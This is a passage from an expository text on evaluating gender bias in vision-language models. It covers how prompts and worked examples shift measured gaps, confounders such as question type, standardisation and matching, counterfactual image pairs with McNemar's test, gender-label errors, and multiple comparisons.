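Changing only the prompt can change a model's gender gap on the same test photographs. In a pronoun test by Xiang and colleagues, MiniCPM-o's gap went from +27.5 points to −27.2 when they put eight captioned photographs of women before each test image. A claim of bias assumes that the gap persists across reasonable changes of prompt, so the evaluator has to decide which changes are reasonable.

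### What a prompt changes

Besides wording the question, a prompt may set the answer format and the order of the options, ask the model to reason before answering, or include worked examples (images with the question already answered). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites tests of language models in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. It also cites a test in which reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

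Some changes to the prompt barely alter the task. "Does the photo show a visible face?" and "Is a face clearly visible?" mean nearly the same thing, and there is no reason to expect either to favour men. The evaluator can treat such wordings as random draws from a large set of equivalent prompts and average the gap over them. Other changes push the gap in a predictable direction. Eight examples in the prompt that all contain "her" make "her" a more likely answer, and averaging the results with those from eight examples that contain "his" would hide the effect.

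Messing counts prompts as equivalent only if they share the task, the benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. One faulty prompt, for example, left out the instruction to answer MMLU questions with a letter, and many responses were cut off at the length limit. Wording accounts for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy when that prompt is excluded, but 70% when it is included and the truncated responses are marked wrong.

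### Worked examples that show one gender

Xiang and colleagues gave six open models zero, two, four, six or eight worked examples. The examples showed only men, only women, or equal numbers of both, or were chosen at random. They ran each setting five times with newly drawn examples. In the pronoun test, an example was a photograph with a complete caption, such as "The nurse and her patient".

The table gives the accuracy gaps on VisoGender's two-person images. The figure after "±" is the standard deviation across the five runs.

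| Model | No examples | Eight male | Eight female | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | +8.9 | +85.4 ± 7.0 | −9.0 ± 6.9 | +50.4 ± 19.2 |
| MiniCPM-o | +45.4 | +37.2 ± 5.9 | −51.8 ± 8.9 | −3.3 ± 11.8 |
| Idefics3 | +8.1 | +50.9 ± 8.0 | −32.3 ± 3.3 | +15.4 ± 3.7 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −35.9 | +30.5 ± 16.3 | −66.5 ± 11.1 | −14.8 ± 15.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | +3.4 | +57.4 ± 10.7 | −54.8 ± 8.0 | +2.6 ± 8.9 |
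| Qwen3-VL | −3.6 | +64.0 ± 9.5 | −41.7 ± 6.4 | +10.7 ± 15.2 |

All six models did better on men after male examples and on women after female ones. The gap differed by 83 to 112 points between these two conditions, far more than chance could explain. Balanced examples did not reliably bring the gap to zero, and Qwen-VL's gap was much larger with them than with no examples.

Comparing male with female examples is safer than comparing either with no examples, because adding any examples also changes the gap. On the one-person images, MiniCPM-o's gap fell from +27.5 with no examples to +8.7 with eight male examples and +1.7 with balanced examples. The gender of the examples therefore explains the 36-point difference between male examples (+8.7) and female examples (−27.2), but not all of the 55-point difference between no examples and female examples.

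Prompt examples of one gender mainly raised errors on the other. Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women in the two-person images after eight male examples, but for only 9.7% after eight female ones. Its error rate for men fell from 11.1% with no examples to 0.2% with eight male ones, a smaller change because the rate was already low. The model's ability to tell men from women hardly changed. Sensitivity, calculated with the signal detection formulas, was about 2.1 with no examples, 1.9 with male examples and 2.2 with female ones.

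The effect on captions was smaller. Phi-3.5-vision's gap on DCI went from zero to +5.5 points with eight male examples and to −9.1 with eight female ones. On COCOBias it moved by about two points each way, and Qwen3-VL showed no consistent effect on either dataset. Examples can also change how often a model mentions gender. Phi-3.5-vision named a gender in 21% of its COCOBias captions without examples, and in 85% to 89% with eight examples that paired human-written captions with generated images. Since neutral captions count as correct, naming gender more often gives the model more chances to be wrong.

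Xiang and colleagues suggest using generated images in the examples to reduce bias. Among captions that named a gender, this narrowed the gap in 24 of 32 comparisons and widened it in six. All but two of the reductions were under half a point, or about five photographs of one gender, so the benefit is small at best.

A developer can also end up with one-sided examples by accident, because some systems automatically select the examples most similar to the test image. The COCOBias pool contained 538 men and 267 women, and automatic selection favoured men. With eight examples chosen this way, Phi-3.5-vision's gap was about +2.3 points, slightly above the +1.9 points with examples of men only. Balancing the pool removed only part of the effect, because the most similar images could still be mostly of one gender.

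### Gendered answers or gendered examples

Visual question answering showed no such effect. Xiang and colleagues tested three models on VisualCoT, with and without a request to reason step by step. Phi-3.5-vision's gap was −6.4 points with no examples and averaged between −4.7 and −7.3 in all 32 settings with examples. This is good evidence that its gap does not depend on the prompt, though the gap may exist because the questions about men are harder.

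The researchers conclude that the gender of the examples matters only when the answer contains gendered language. Their experiment can't establish this, because in the pronoun test an example of a man is also an example of the answer "his". In VisualCoT, the answers were words such as "sitting", which the researchers did not deliberately link to either gender in the examples.

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, created such a link in medical images. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and varied how often the examples of each group in the prompt showed disease. When most dark-skin examples were malignant and most light-skin examples were benign, the models tended to call new lesions on dark skin malignant more often. The rates of positive answers differed by up to 30 percentage points between skin tones. When the models checked chest radiographs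 for a collapsed lung, the rates differed by about 10 points between the sexes. None of the answers contained gendered language, so Xiang and colleagues' proposed rule is too narrow.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker for sex because the models were worse at telling a patient's sex from a radiograph than at recognising skin tone. But their radiograph test set had only 50 patients of each sex. If a model answers "yes" about half the time, the standard error of the difference between the sexes is 10 points, as large as the effect. When disease was equally common among the male and female examples, GPT-4o and Gemini showed little sex difference, but a test of this size could easily miss a difference of 15 points. Xu and colleagues excluded Claude because it refused too often.

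Balanced examples can create a gap. GPT-4o treated the two skin tones almost alike without examples, but with balanced ones it predicted malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Its F1 score rose for dark skin and fell for light skin whether the examples showed dark skin, light skin or both, so examples do not always improve performance on the group they show.

### Rewording the question

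*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested three wordings of each question on four models. The models had to identify wavy hair in CelebA, race in FairFace (a set of face photographs) and visible faces in FACET. Tan and colleagues conclude that results were broadly consistent across wordings, with a few extreme cases.

The reported gaps show size but not direction, which hides several reversals. Overall accuracy can show the direction, because it is the average of the two groups' accuracies weighted by group size. With the third wording on CelebA, Gemma 3 12B was right on 65.0% of images of one gender and 88.6% of the other, and its overall accuracy was 74.8%. The gender with lower accuracy must therefore make up about 58% of the images, which is the share of women. With the first wording, the same calculation gives 42%,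 the share of men, so the model was less accurate on men.

The next table gives the gaps for the three wordings in order, with the direction restored.

| Model | Wavy hair, CelebA | Race, FairFace | Visible face, FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | −13.0, −12.0, −8.9 | +2.0, −5.5, −2.5 | +5.1, +4.4, −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −25.3, −31.3, −32.3 | −2.8, −3.7, −3.3 | +6.1, +6.2, +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.8, −3.9, +23.6 | −4.1, −4.6, −4.5 | −2.8, −2.6, 1.4 (direction unclear) |
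| Llama 3.2 11B | +9.6, +10.2, no result | −4.2, −4.7, −3.8 | +7.2, +4.8, −6.0 |

The gap changes sign in four of the twelve cases. Gemma's gap on CelebA changes the most, although Tan and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL as the extreme case.

Several of these reversals probably reflect a change in which answer the model tends to give. Two thirds of the *FACET* images have the same right answer. Llama's accuracy there fell from 67% with the first wording to 38% with the third, which suggests that it went from mostly giving the common answer to mostly giving the less common one. When a model switches from always giving one answer to always giving the other, its gap stays the same size but changes sign, even though the model is no better at telling the two cases apart for one gender than for the other.

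The third CelebA wording may also not be equivalent to the others. It reads "Classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy. Output: Yes or No", without specifying which hair type "Yes" refers to. Llama often gave answers that did not fit the format. Discarding prompts with low accuracy would not have excluded this wording, because Gemma's accuracy was highest with it.

### Images, prompts and repeated answers

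For equivalent prompts, the evaluator can add prompt variation to the standard error. Let $s_I$ be the error from the choice of images, $s_P$ the standard deviation of the gap across wordings, and $s_R$ the error from randomness in the answers when the evaluator runs one prompt once. If these sources are independent, averaging over $V$ prompts with $R$ runs of each gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{s_I^2 + \frac{s_P^2}{V} + \frac{s_R^2}{VR}}$$

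Suppose the image error is 4 points, the prompt standard deviation is 3 points, and the answers are repeatable, so $s_R$ is zero. With one prompt, the total error is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$ points. Averaging over ten prompts reduces it to $\sqrt{16 + 0.9}$, or about 4.1 points.

| Images | One prompt | Ten prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Four times as many | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
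| Unlimited | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Adding prompts cannot reduce the error below 4 points on the original split, because every prompt uses the same photographs. If the women's images happen to be unusually dark, that can affect the results for all ten prompts. With a single prompt, the error cannot fall below 3 points however many images are added, because a wording that favours men also favours them on the new photographs.

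Prompt variation can be much larger than image error. With eight randomly chosen examples in the prompt, InternVL3.5's gap on the two-person images averaged −3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points across the five runs, compared with an image error of about 5 points. Some of the variation arose because a random set of eight can contain more men than women. With four of each, the standard deviation fell to 8.9 points.

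In a small split, however, some of the apparent prompt variation is image noise. Suppose that two wordings favour neither gender but disagree on a random 10% of photographs, with one wording right and the other wrong. With 115 images per gender, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{115} + \frac{0.1}{115}} = 4.2 \text{ points}$$

The gap may therefore differ by 5 points between two prompts even if changing the prompt affects accuracy for men and women equally. This part of the variation does shrink with more images. The evaluator can check for it by applying the paired test for two models to two prompts instead.

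Repeated runs reduce the randomness in a model's answers, which Wang calls prediction noise, but not the data noise from the choice of questions. In comparisons between pairs of language models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated answers made those comparisons much more precise. The benefit is probably smaller for a gender gap, because the comparison cannot be paired image by image. Answers can also vary at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness by always choosing the most probable word. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at that setting.

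### What the usual standard error leaves out

Messing calls the combined uncertainty from items, prompts, models and scoring "total evaluation error". For safety ratings and political ideology, Messing found that naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, so the correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide as the usual ones.

Those figures are not estimates of prompt sensitivity. In the safety test, three language models judged whether other models' responses were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. The choice of judge could matter for VisualCoT, where Xiang and colleagues used a single language model to grade the answers, but their pronoun and caption tests use fixed scoring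 rules.

The percentages also describe an average score, not a difference between genders. If a strict judge or a confusing prompt lowers accuracy by 5 points for everyone, the gap doesn't change. Only an effect that differs by gender makes the gap more uncertain, so Messing's result doesn't by itself justify doubling the standard error of a gender gap.

In Messing's simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, naive 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt worked reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the true average across judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around the result for that judge and prompt. Testing more photographs with only one prompt can create the same false confidence.

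### A mixed model for the gap

A mixed model estimates these sources of variation together. It combines fixed effects, which are specific quantities such as the average gender gap, with random effects, which describe variation across a sample of images or prompts. For the score $y_{iv}$ on image $i$ with prompt $v$, a simple version is

$$y_{iv} = \mu + \gamma g_i + a_i + b_v + d_v g_i + e_{iv}$$

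Here $g_i$ is +½ for an image of a man and −½ for an image of a woman, so $\gamma$ is the average gap. The term $a_i$ measures how easy image $i$ is, and $b_v$ measures how easy prompt $v$ is for both genders. The gender-by-prompt term, $d_v g_i$, lets the gap vary by prompt, so the gap for prompt $v$ is $\gamma + d_v$. Everything else, including an image being hard with only one wording, goes into $e_{iv}$.

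With $n$ images per gender and $V$ prompts, the variance of the estimated average gap is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\gamma) = \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{V} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{nV}$$

The prompt's general difficulty, $b_v$, cancels out of the gap because it affects men and women equally. A model without the gender-by-prompt term omits $\sigma_d^2/V$, so its interval is too narrow. The omission is easy to overlook because the model may still include a random effect for prompts.

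Deliberate changes to the prompt belong among the fixed effects. For the experiment with worked examples, the evaluator would add a term for how the gap differs between male and female examples. The random prompt effect would cover only the variation between draws of the same kind of example. When accuracy is close to 100%, a logistic mixed model is better because it keeps predicted accuracies between 0 and 100%, but the evaluator then has to convert its predictions into percentage points to report a gap.

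A mixed model cannot make up for having very few prompts. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five prompts runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With ten prompts, it still runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times. The same uncertainty applies to the standard deviations from five runs in Xiang and colleagues.

### When to average over prompts

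Averaging the gap across prompts suits a general claim about a model, such as "this model recognises men's occupations more accurately", because the claim is meant to hold for more than one wording. The evaluator should write several equivalent prompts before seeing any gaps, use all of them on the same images, and report the average gap and the variation across prompts. The individual gaps are worth publishing too, because large gaps in opposite directions can average to near zero.

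If a company's product uses the same prompt for every customer's photograph, the company only needs to measure the gap with that prompt, because that is the gap its customers experience. How much the gap varies across other prompts doesn't matter here, so the evaluation budget is better spent on more images. But the result may not hold after the company rewrites the prompt, so it needs to test again whenever it does.

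Many products fall between these cases because users write their own questions or software selects the worked examples. The evaluator should then sample prompts in proportion to how often the product would encounter them. If software selects the examples, the evaluator should run the product's selection system on the product's pool of images, because a test with balanced examples could miss a gap that occurs in normal use.

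## When images of men and women differ in more than gender

A gender gap in accuracy can persist with more images and reworded prompts even if gender doesn't cause it. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a benchmark's easy questions and 60% of its hard ones, whether the image shows a man or a woman. If 70% of the questions about images of men are easy, but only 50% of those about images of women are, the model will score 81% on the men's images and 75% on the women's.

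| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on men | 90% | 60% | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% |
| Accuracy on women | 90% | 60% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75% |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | +6 points |

With 1,065 images per gender, the standard error of the overall gap is 1.8 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. More images with the same mix of questions would not remove it.

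Question type is a confounder here, a feature other than gender that differs between the splits and affects accuracy. With two question types, the gap it creates is the difference in their shares between the splits multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the types, or 0.20 × 30 = 6 points. An evaluator can use this product to judge whether a suspected confounder is large enough to explain an observed gap. Phi-3.5-vision's gap of −6.4 points on VisualCoT is too large for chance and persisted across prompts. If that model scores 30 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones, easy questions would have to be about 21 percentage points more common among the women's images to explain the whole gap.

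A confounder can also reverse a gap, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. If the model in the example were 2 points more accurate on images of women for both types of question, its overall accuracy would still be 4 points higher on images of men.

### Predicting gender without seeing the person

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota and colleagues measured how much images of men and women differ in more than gender in four benchmarks. They reduced each image to one kind of information and trained a classifier to predict the gender label from it. They shrank the image to 8 by 8 pixels to test colour, replaced it with a list of what an object detector found to test objects, and blacked out the person to test background. The samples contained equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

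| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects are the best predictor in every benchmark. Some of the colour results are less certain. The COCO-gender test set has only about 310 images after balancing, so 56.3% is about two standard errors above chance.

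The object lists also include clothing, not just surroundings. The paper's example lists a tennis racket, which is part of the scene, and a skirt, which is one of the cues annotators use to judge gender. Part of the 71% to 81% therefore probably reflects how the people present themselves, and not everyone would call that a confounder.

### What happens when the features change

A feature that differs by gender distorts a comparison only if it also affects the model's answers. To test this, Hirota and colleagues altered the images by shifting the hues, changing the brightness, blacking out 10% to 30% of the detected objects, or blurring the background. People who judged a sample of the altered images agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time.

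Six models that answer in text then responded to 81 questions about personality, skills and occupations. The score is the "yes" rate for men minus the rate for women, so it is not an accuracy gap. The headline result is that slight alterations to the images shifted this score by up to 175%. Stronger alterations shifted it by up to 203%. These percentages are relative to the original scores, which were small.

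| Model, benchmark and alteration | Original score (points) | New score (points) | Change (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender, light blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MIAP, heavy blur | −0.65 | −1.97 | 1.32 | 203% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender, 30% of objects masked | −3.69 | −2.52 | 1.17 | 32% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE, light blur | +3.82 | +4.92 | 1.10 | 29% |

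All four scores changed by 1 to 2 points, but the relative changes differ by a factor of seven. A relative change becomes unstable as the original score approaches zero. On MIAP, light blurring moved mPLUG-Owl3's score from +0.02 to −0.15, which would be a relative change of 850%. The researchers excluded scores below half a point for this reason, but 0.65 is just above that limit.

Small scores also explain the most striking change in the rankings. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased when the researchers masked objects. Its original score of 0.65 points was only slightly below the next two models' scores of 0.68 and 0.72, so its first place meant very little.

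The results show that the models' answers depend on the surroundings, but not that the surroundings caused the original difference between men and women. If backgrounds had caused it, blurring them should bring the score closer to zero, but light blurring moved it further from zero in 11 of the 19 reported cases, including the 175% one. Masking 10% of the objects moved the score closer to zero in 13 of the 19, which is weak evidence that objects contributed. The paper's theoretical argument is that altering a feature unrelated to gender should not change the score, but this assumes that the altered features have the same overall distribution as the originals, which is not true of blurred backgrounds.

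Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting this sensitivity with every bias score. They would call a model with a score of 5 points and an average shift of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 3 points and a shift of 50%. Those shifts equal 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the first model's score would typically stay between 4.5 and 5.5 and the second's between 1.5 and 4.5. The second model still looks less biased. Reporting the shift in points avoids this problem.

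### Standardising, regression and matching

Standardising removes the effect of a known confounder by giving both genders the same mix of questions. The evaluator computes the gap within each type $k$ and averages the results with a common set of weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

$$\text{standardised gap} = 100 \times \sum_k w_k\,(p_{M,k} - p_{W,k})$$

If each weight is the average of the type's share among men and its share among women, the rest of the overall gap is exactly the part due to the different mixes. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this decomposition in 1955. With $s$ for a type's share and a bar for the average over the two genders, it is

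$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \left[\sum_k \bar s_k\,(p_{M,k}-p_{W,k}) + \sum_k \bar p_k\,(s_{M,k}-s_{W,k})\right]$$

In the opening example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, which accounts for all 6 points.

The choice of weights matters when the gap differs between types. If the gap is +10 points on easy questions and −10 on hard ones, the standardised gap is +4 with the men's mix and zero with the women's. A single figure would hide the variation between types, so the evaluator should also report the gap for each type.

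Standardising need not reduce precision. In the opening example, with 100 images per gender, the standard error is 5.8 points before standardising and 5.6 after. The standard error rises when a type contains very few images of one gender, because the accuracy estimate for that gender and type then depends on those few images. If a type has no images of women, the method cannot compute a gap for it.

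Regression adjustment can handle several features at once, including ones measured on a scale, such as the size of the person in the frame. A simple version is

$$y_i = \mu + \gamma g_i + \beta_1 x_{1i} + \beta_2 x_{2i} + \dots + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score on image $i$, $g_i$ is +½ for men and −½ for women, and the $x$ terms are the other features. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the gap between men and women with the same features. This version assumes that each feature has a straight-line effect and that the gap is the same at every value. It will also produce an answer when the splits barely overlap. If nearly all the men fill the frame and nearly all the women stand in the distance, the adjusted gap depends on the assumed line, since the data contain almost no comparable images.

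Matching makes such a lack of overlap visible. The evaluator pairs each image of a man with a similar image of a woman and discards any left unpaired. With 100 images per gender in the opening example, matching on question type gives 50 easy pairs and 30 hard pairs, and leaves out 20 images of each gender. The result applies only to the matched images.

Objects and backgrounds vary too much to match directly, but images can be matched on their propensity score, which here is the probability that an image shows a man, predicted from those features alone. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that matching on this score balances the features used to predict it. Hirota and colleagues' classifiers could supply the scores. They predicted gender from objects with 71% to 81% accuracy, which suggests that many men and women appear with similar objects. If accuracy were near 100%, almost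 no images could be matched.

None of these methods can correct for features that nobody recorded. Two "easy" questions may still differ in ways that the label misses.

### Topic as a confounder in SONIC-O1

*SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 231 videos covering 13 topics, such as job interviews and courtroom proceedings. The models answered multiple-choice questions, located events in time, and wrote summaries that another language model graded from 0 to 10. All eight scored higher on summaries of videos with women, by 0.17 to 0.66 points, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them.

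Different topics in the men's and women's videos could produce a difference of that size. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had the 0.66-point difference, averaged 8.33 on job interviews and 5.04 on the Olympics. If the men's videos had a share of Olympics videos 20 percentage points higher than the women's, and a share of job interviews 20 points lower, that alone would create a difference of 0.20 × 3.29 = 0.66 points. Video length could also contribute, since Gemini averaged 8.16 on videos under five minutes and 6.11 on those of five to 20 minutes.

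Radwan and colleagues compared groups within topics, but the result they report is for race. Models summarised videos of Asian people better than videos of Black people, and this difference persisted within topics for five of the eight models. Topic probably does not fully explain the difference for those five, although accent, background noise and video quality could still contribute. For the other three, topic may explain the difference, or there may have been too few videos to detect it within topics, since the 13 topics average 18 videos each. Attributing the gender difference in summaries to gender would require the same analysis.

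The paper's appendix reports better performance on videos of women "across all models and tasks", but its results contradict this. On multiple-choice questions, seven of the eight models were more accurate on videos of men, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The significance tests found no meaningful gender effect on that task.

### Counterfactual pairs and McNemar's test

A counterfactual pair consists of two images meant to differ only in the gender of the person shown. If the edit succeeds, the background, the lighting and the question are the same for both, and so are any features that nobody recorded.

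Pairs also make the gap more precise. Each pair has one of four outcomes, as in this invented example with 115 pairs.

| | Right on the woman | Wrong on the woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the man** | 98 | 10 |
| **Wrong on the man** | 2 | 5 |

The model is right on 108 images of men and 100 of women, a gap of +7.0 points. The gap comes entirely from the 12 discordant pairs, because the other 103 pairs have the same result for both images. If the model is right only on the man in $b$ pairs and only on the woman in $c$ pairs, the gap is $100 \times (b-c)/n$ points for $n$ pairs.

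If gender makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The count $b$ then has a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a variance of $(b+c)/4$. Subtracting the mean from $b$ and dividing by the square root of the variance gives

$$z = \frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{(b+c)/4}} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This is Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, usually written in the squared form $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. With few discordant pairs, the evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. The chance that 12 tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly is 0.04.

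The standard error of the paired gap is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{100}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 2.9 points here, which gives a 95% interval of +1.2 to +12.7. If the same accuracies came from 115 men and 115 women in unrelated photographs, the standard error would be 3.9 points, the interval would run from −0.6 to +14.5, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.11. An unpaired test would need about 197 images per gender to match the paired one. The benefit is larger when the model tends to be right or wrong on both images of a pair, and it disappears if the two results are unrelated.

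### How researchers generate pairs

Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in gender, so researchers generate them. *GenderBias-VL* used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to create pictures of people at work, then prompted an editing model to "turn her into a male" or "turn him into a female". Automatic filters kept a pair only if each image showed one person and CLIP classified both as the intended gender. The model being tested chooses between two similar occupations, such as chief executive and executive secretary.

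Editing images in both directions, from man to woman and from woman to man, protects against one artefact, the accuracy a model loses because an image was edited. Suppose that a model is $\delta$ points more accurate on men and that editing an image lowers its accuracy by $e$ points. When the original shows a man, the woman's image is the edited one, so the measured gap in favour of men is $\delta + e$. When the original shows a woman, the gap is $\delta - e$. The average of the two gaps is $\delta$ if editing does equal damage in both directions.

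The main score in *GenderBias-VL* measures stereotyping rather than an accuracy gap. It equals the men's accuracy advantage on the male-dominated occupation minus their advantage on the female-dominated one, all divided by two. A model that is 5 points better on men in both occupations therefore scores zero. If the model is instead 5 points better on male executives and 5 points better on female secretaries, it scores 5, although its accuracy gap over the two occupations is zero. An evaluator who wants the accuracy gap can average the two advantages.

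The 34,581 question pairs also come from only 5,924 image pairs, so each image pair is used in almost six question pairs on average. McNemar's test assumes the question pairs are independent, so it would overstate the precision.

In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated images in sets. Each set shows one occupation with, for example, every combination of two genders and six races. To keep the composition similar within a set, they shared part of the image generator's attention patterns across its images. They produced 5.4 million images and kept about 171,000 after filtering. They used these to study which people a model retrieves for a neutral description, but the images could also be used to test accuracy.

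### Artefacts in generated images

Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing in their experiments because image generators reproduce gender and racial stereotypes and may change several features at once. They acknowledge that synthetic benchmarks built around faces remove many of the background differences in real photographs.

Howard and colleagues measured how often image generation failed. They inspected 1,200 images before the final filter and found that 90.8% showed the intended occupation, gender and race. The person's gender was unclear in 5.2% of the images, an intended woman was not shown in 2.2%, an intended man was not shown in 0.8%, and the person was out of frame or out of focus in 1.0%. After the filter, 97.5% of the images were good, with rates of 99% for men and 96% for women.

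This remaining difference could create a gap in a pronoun test. If all the failures showed the wrong gender, a perfect model would score 99% on men and 96% on women. The risk is greater for some groups. Before the final filter, 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women did not show a woman, while all of those meant to show Middle Eastern men showed a man.

Other artefacts affect particular occupations. In the images Howard and colleagues examined, the generator never produced a male midwife or a male maid. A filter can remove such failures, but the remaining pairs over-represent occupations that the generator can easily depict as either gender.

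Filtering with CLIP also tends to keep pictures in which CLIP easily recognises gender. Many vision-language models use CLIP to process images, so they may make fewer mistakes on these pictures than on ordinary photographs. Evaluators can reduce these risks by having people check a random sample of pairs, without knowing which image was edited, and by reporting failures separately for men and women.

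### Errors in gender labels

Real photographs have a similar problem when annotators misjudge gender. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) note in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* that annotator bias is unavoidable unless the people in the images label themselves. The effect of these errors on the accuracy gap depends on whether gender is the correct answer to the question or is only used to split the images into groups.

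When gender only determines the split, random label errors shrink the gap. Suppose that a share $e_M$ of the images labelled as men actually show women and a share $e_W$ of those labelled as women show men. If the mislabelled images are as hard as the others, the measured gap is

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - e_M - e_W) \times \text{true gap}$$

With 5% errors in each split, a true gap of 6 points appears as 5.4. Such errors cannot create a gap where none exists.

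Labelling errors can create a gender gap in a pronoun or captioning test, because the gender label is also the right answer. If annotators mislabel 1% of the images in the men's split and 3% in the women's, a perfect model will show a gap of +2 points. That is larger than any gap Xiang and colleagues found on COCOBias without worked examples.

Labelling errors may also depend on the image. If annotators tend to label blurred figures as men, the women's split loses some of its hardest images and the men's split gains them, which makes the model look better on women. The formula for random errors does not cover this case. A second annotator can label the images independently, and the evaluator can check whether the gap changes without the disputed images. For *SONIC-O1*, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the gender labels and people verified them. This is a weaker check than independent labelling, because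 reviewers who see a suggested answer may accept it too readily.

### Whether to adjust

Users experience the unadjusted gap. If women ask a product harder questions, or send it photographs that are harder to interpret, it serves them less well even when the adjusted gap is zero. Adjusting for everything associated with gender can make almost any disparity disappear. Hirota and colleagues therefore tested whole images instead of cropping them to the person, since real photographs include backgrounds.

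But the mix of questions in a benchmark rarely matches the mix in use. If 70% of the men's questions are easy only because of how researchers collected them, users won't experience the 6-point gap. The adjusted gap also shows what to fix. In the opening example, training on more images of women would do little, while improving the model on hard questions would raise accuracy for both men and women and narrow the gap.

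People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about which features to adjust for. Hirota and colleagues draw a diagram in which gender influences a feature, such as the objects in the picture, and the feature influences the answer. Adjusting for the feature therefore removes part of gender's total effect. The case for adjusting is strong when the association between gender and the feature comes from how the dataset was assembled. It is weaker for clothing or hair. If a model fails on people with long hair, most of those it fails on may be women, and adjusting for hair length would hide that.

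If the right answers differ between images of men and women, that difference is usually worth adjusting for when the claim is about how well a model perceives each gender. Lee and colleagues describe a fairness criterion, equality of odds, that compares groups separately for each right answer. For a medical test, that means comparing diseased men with diseased women and healthy men with healthy women. This would remove the gaps that unequal disease rates produced in the edema example.

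An evaluator making a claim about a product should weight the question types for each gender by how often the product's users encounter them. A claim that a model processes images of women less well should rest on the adjusted gap. Readers can calculate both gaps if the evaluator publishes the accuracy and the number of images for each gender within each question type.

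## When many gaps are tested at once

A claim of bias also requires that the evaluator did not pick the gap out of many. Splitting accuracy by question type, occupation or prompt produces more gaps to test, and where there is no true gap, every test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For $m$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

which is 64% for 20 tests and 84% for 36. Tests that share images or answers are not independent, which changes this probability, but the expected number of false alarms is still $0.05m$.

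The number of tests grows quickly. Xiang and colleagues report 27 gaps without worked examples, and more than 500 in total once they add experiments with two to eight examples, chosen in up to six ways. *GenderBias-VL* covers 177 occupations, so testing each one separately would produce about nine false alarms for a model with no true gaps. Comparing intersecting groups increases the number of tests even faster, because $K$ groups form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Two sexes and four racial groups make eight groups and 28 pairs. The 2,592 European groups that Himmelreich and colleagues count would make about 3.4 million pairs.

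The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) limits the number of tests by comparing each group once, with people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it would compare women under 25 with men of 25 and over. For $K$ groups, this takes $K$ tests, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$, but a gap could then come from age, gender or both.

### A radiology study with 288 comparisons

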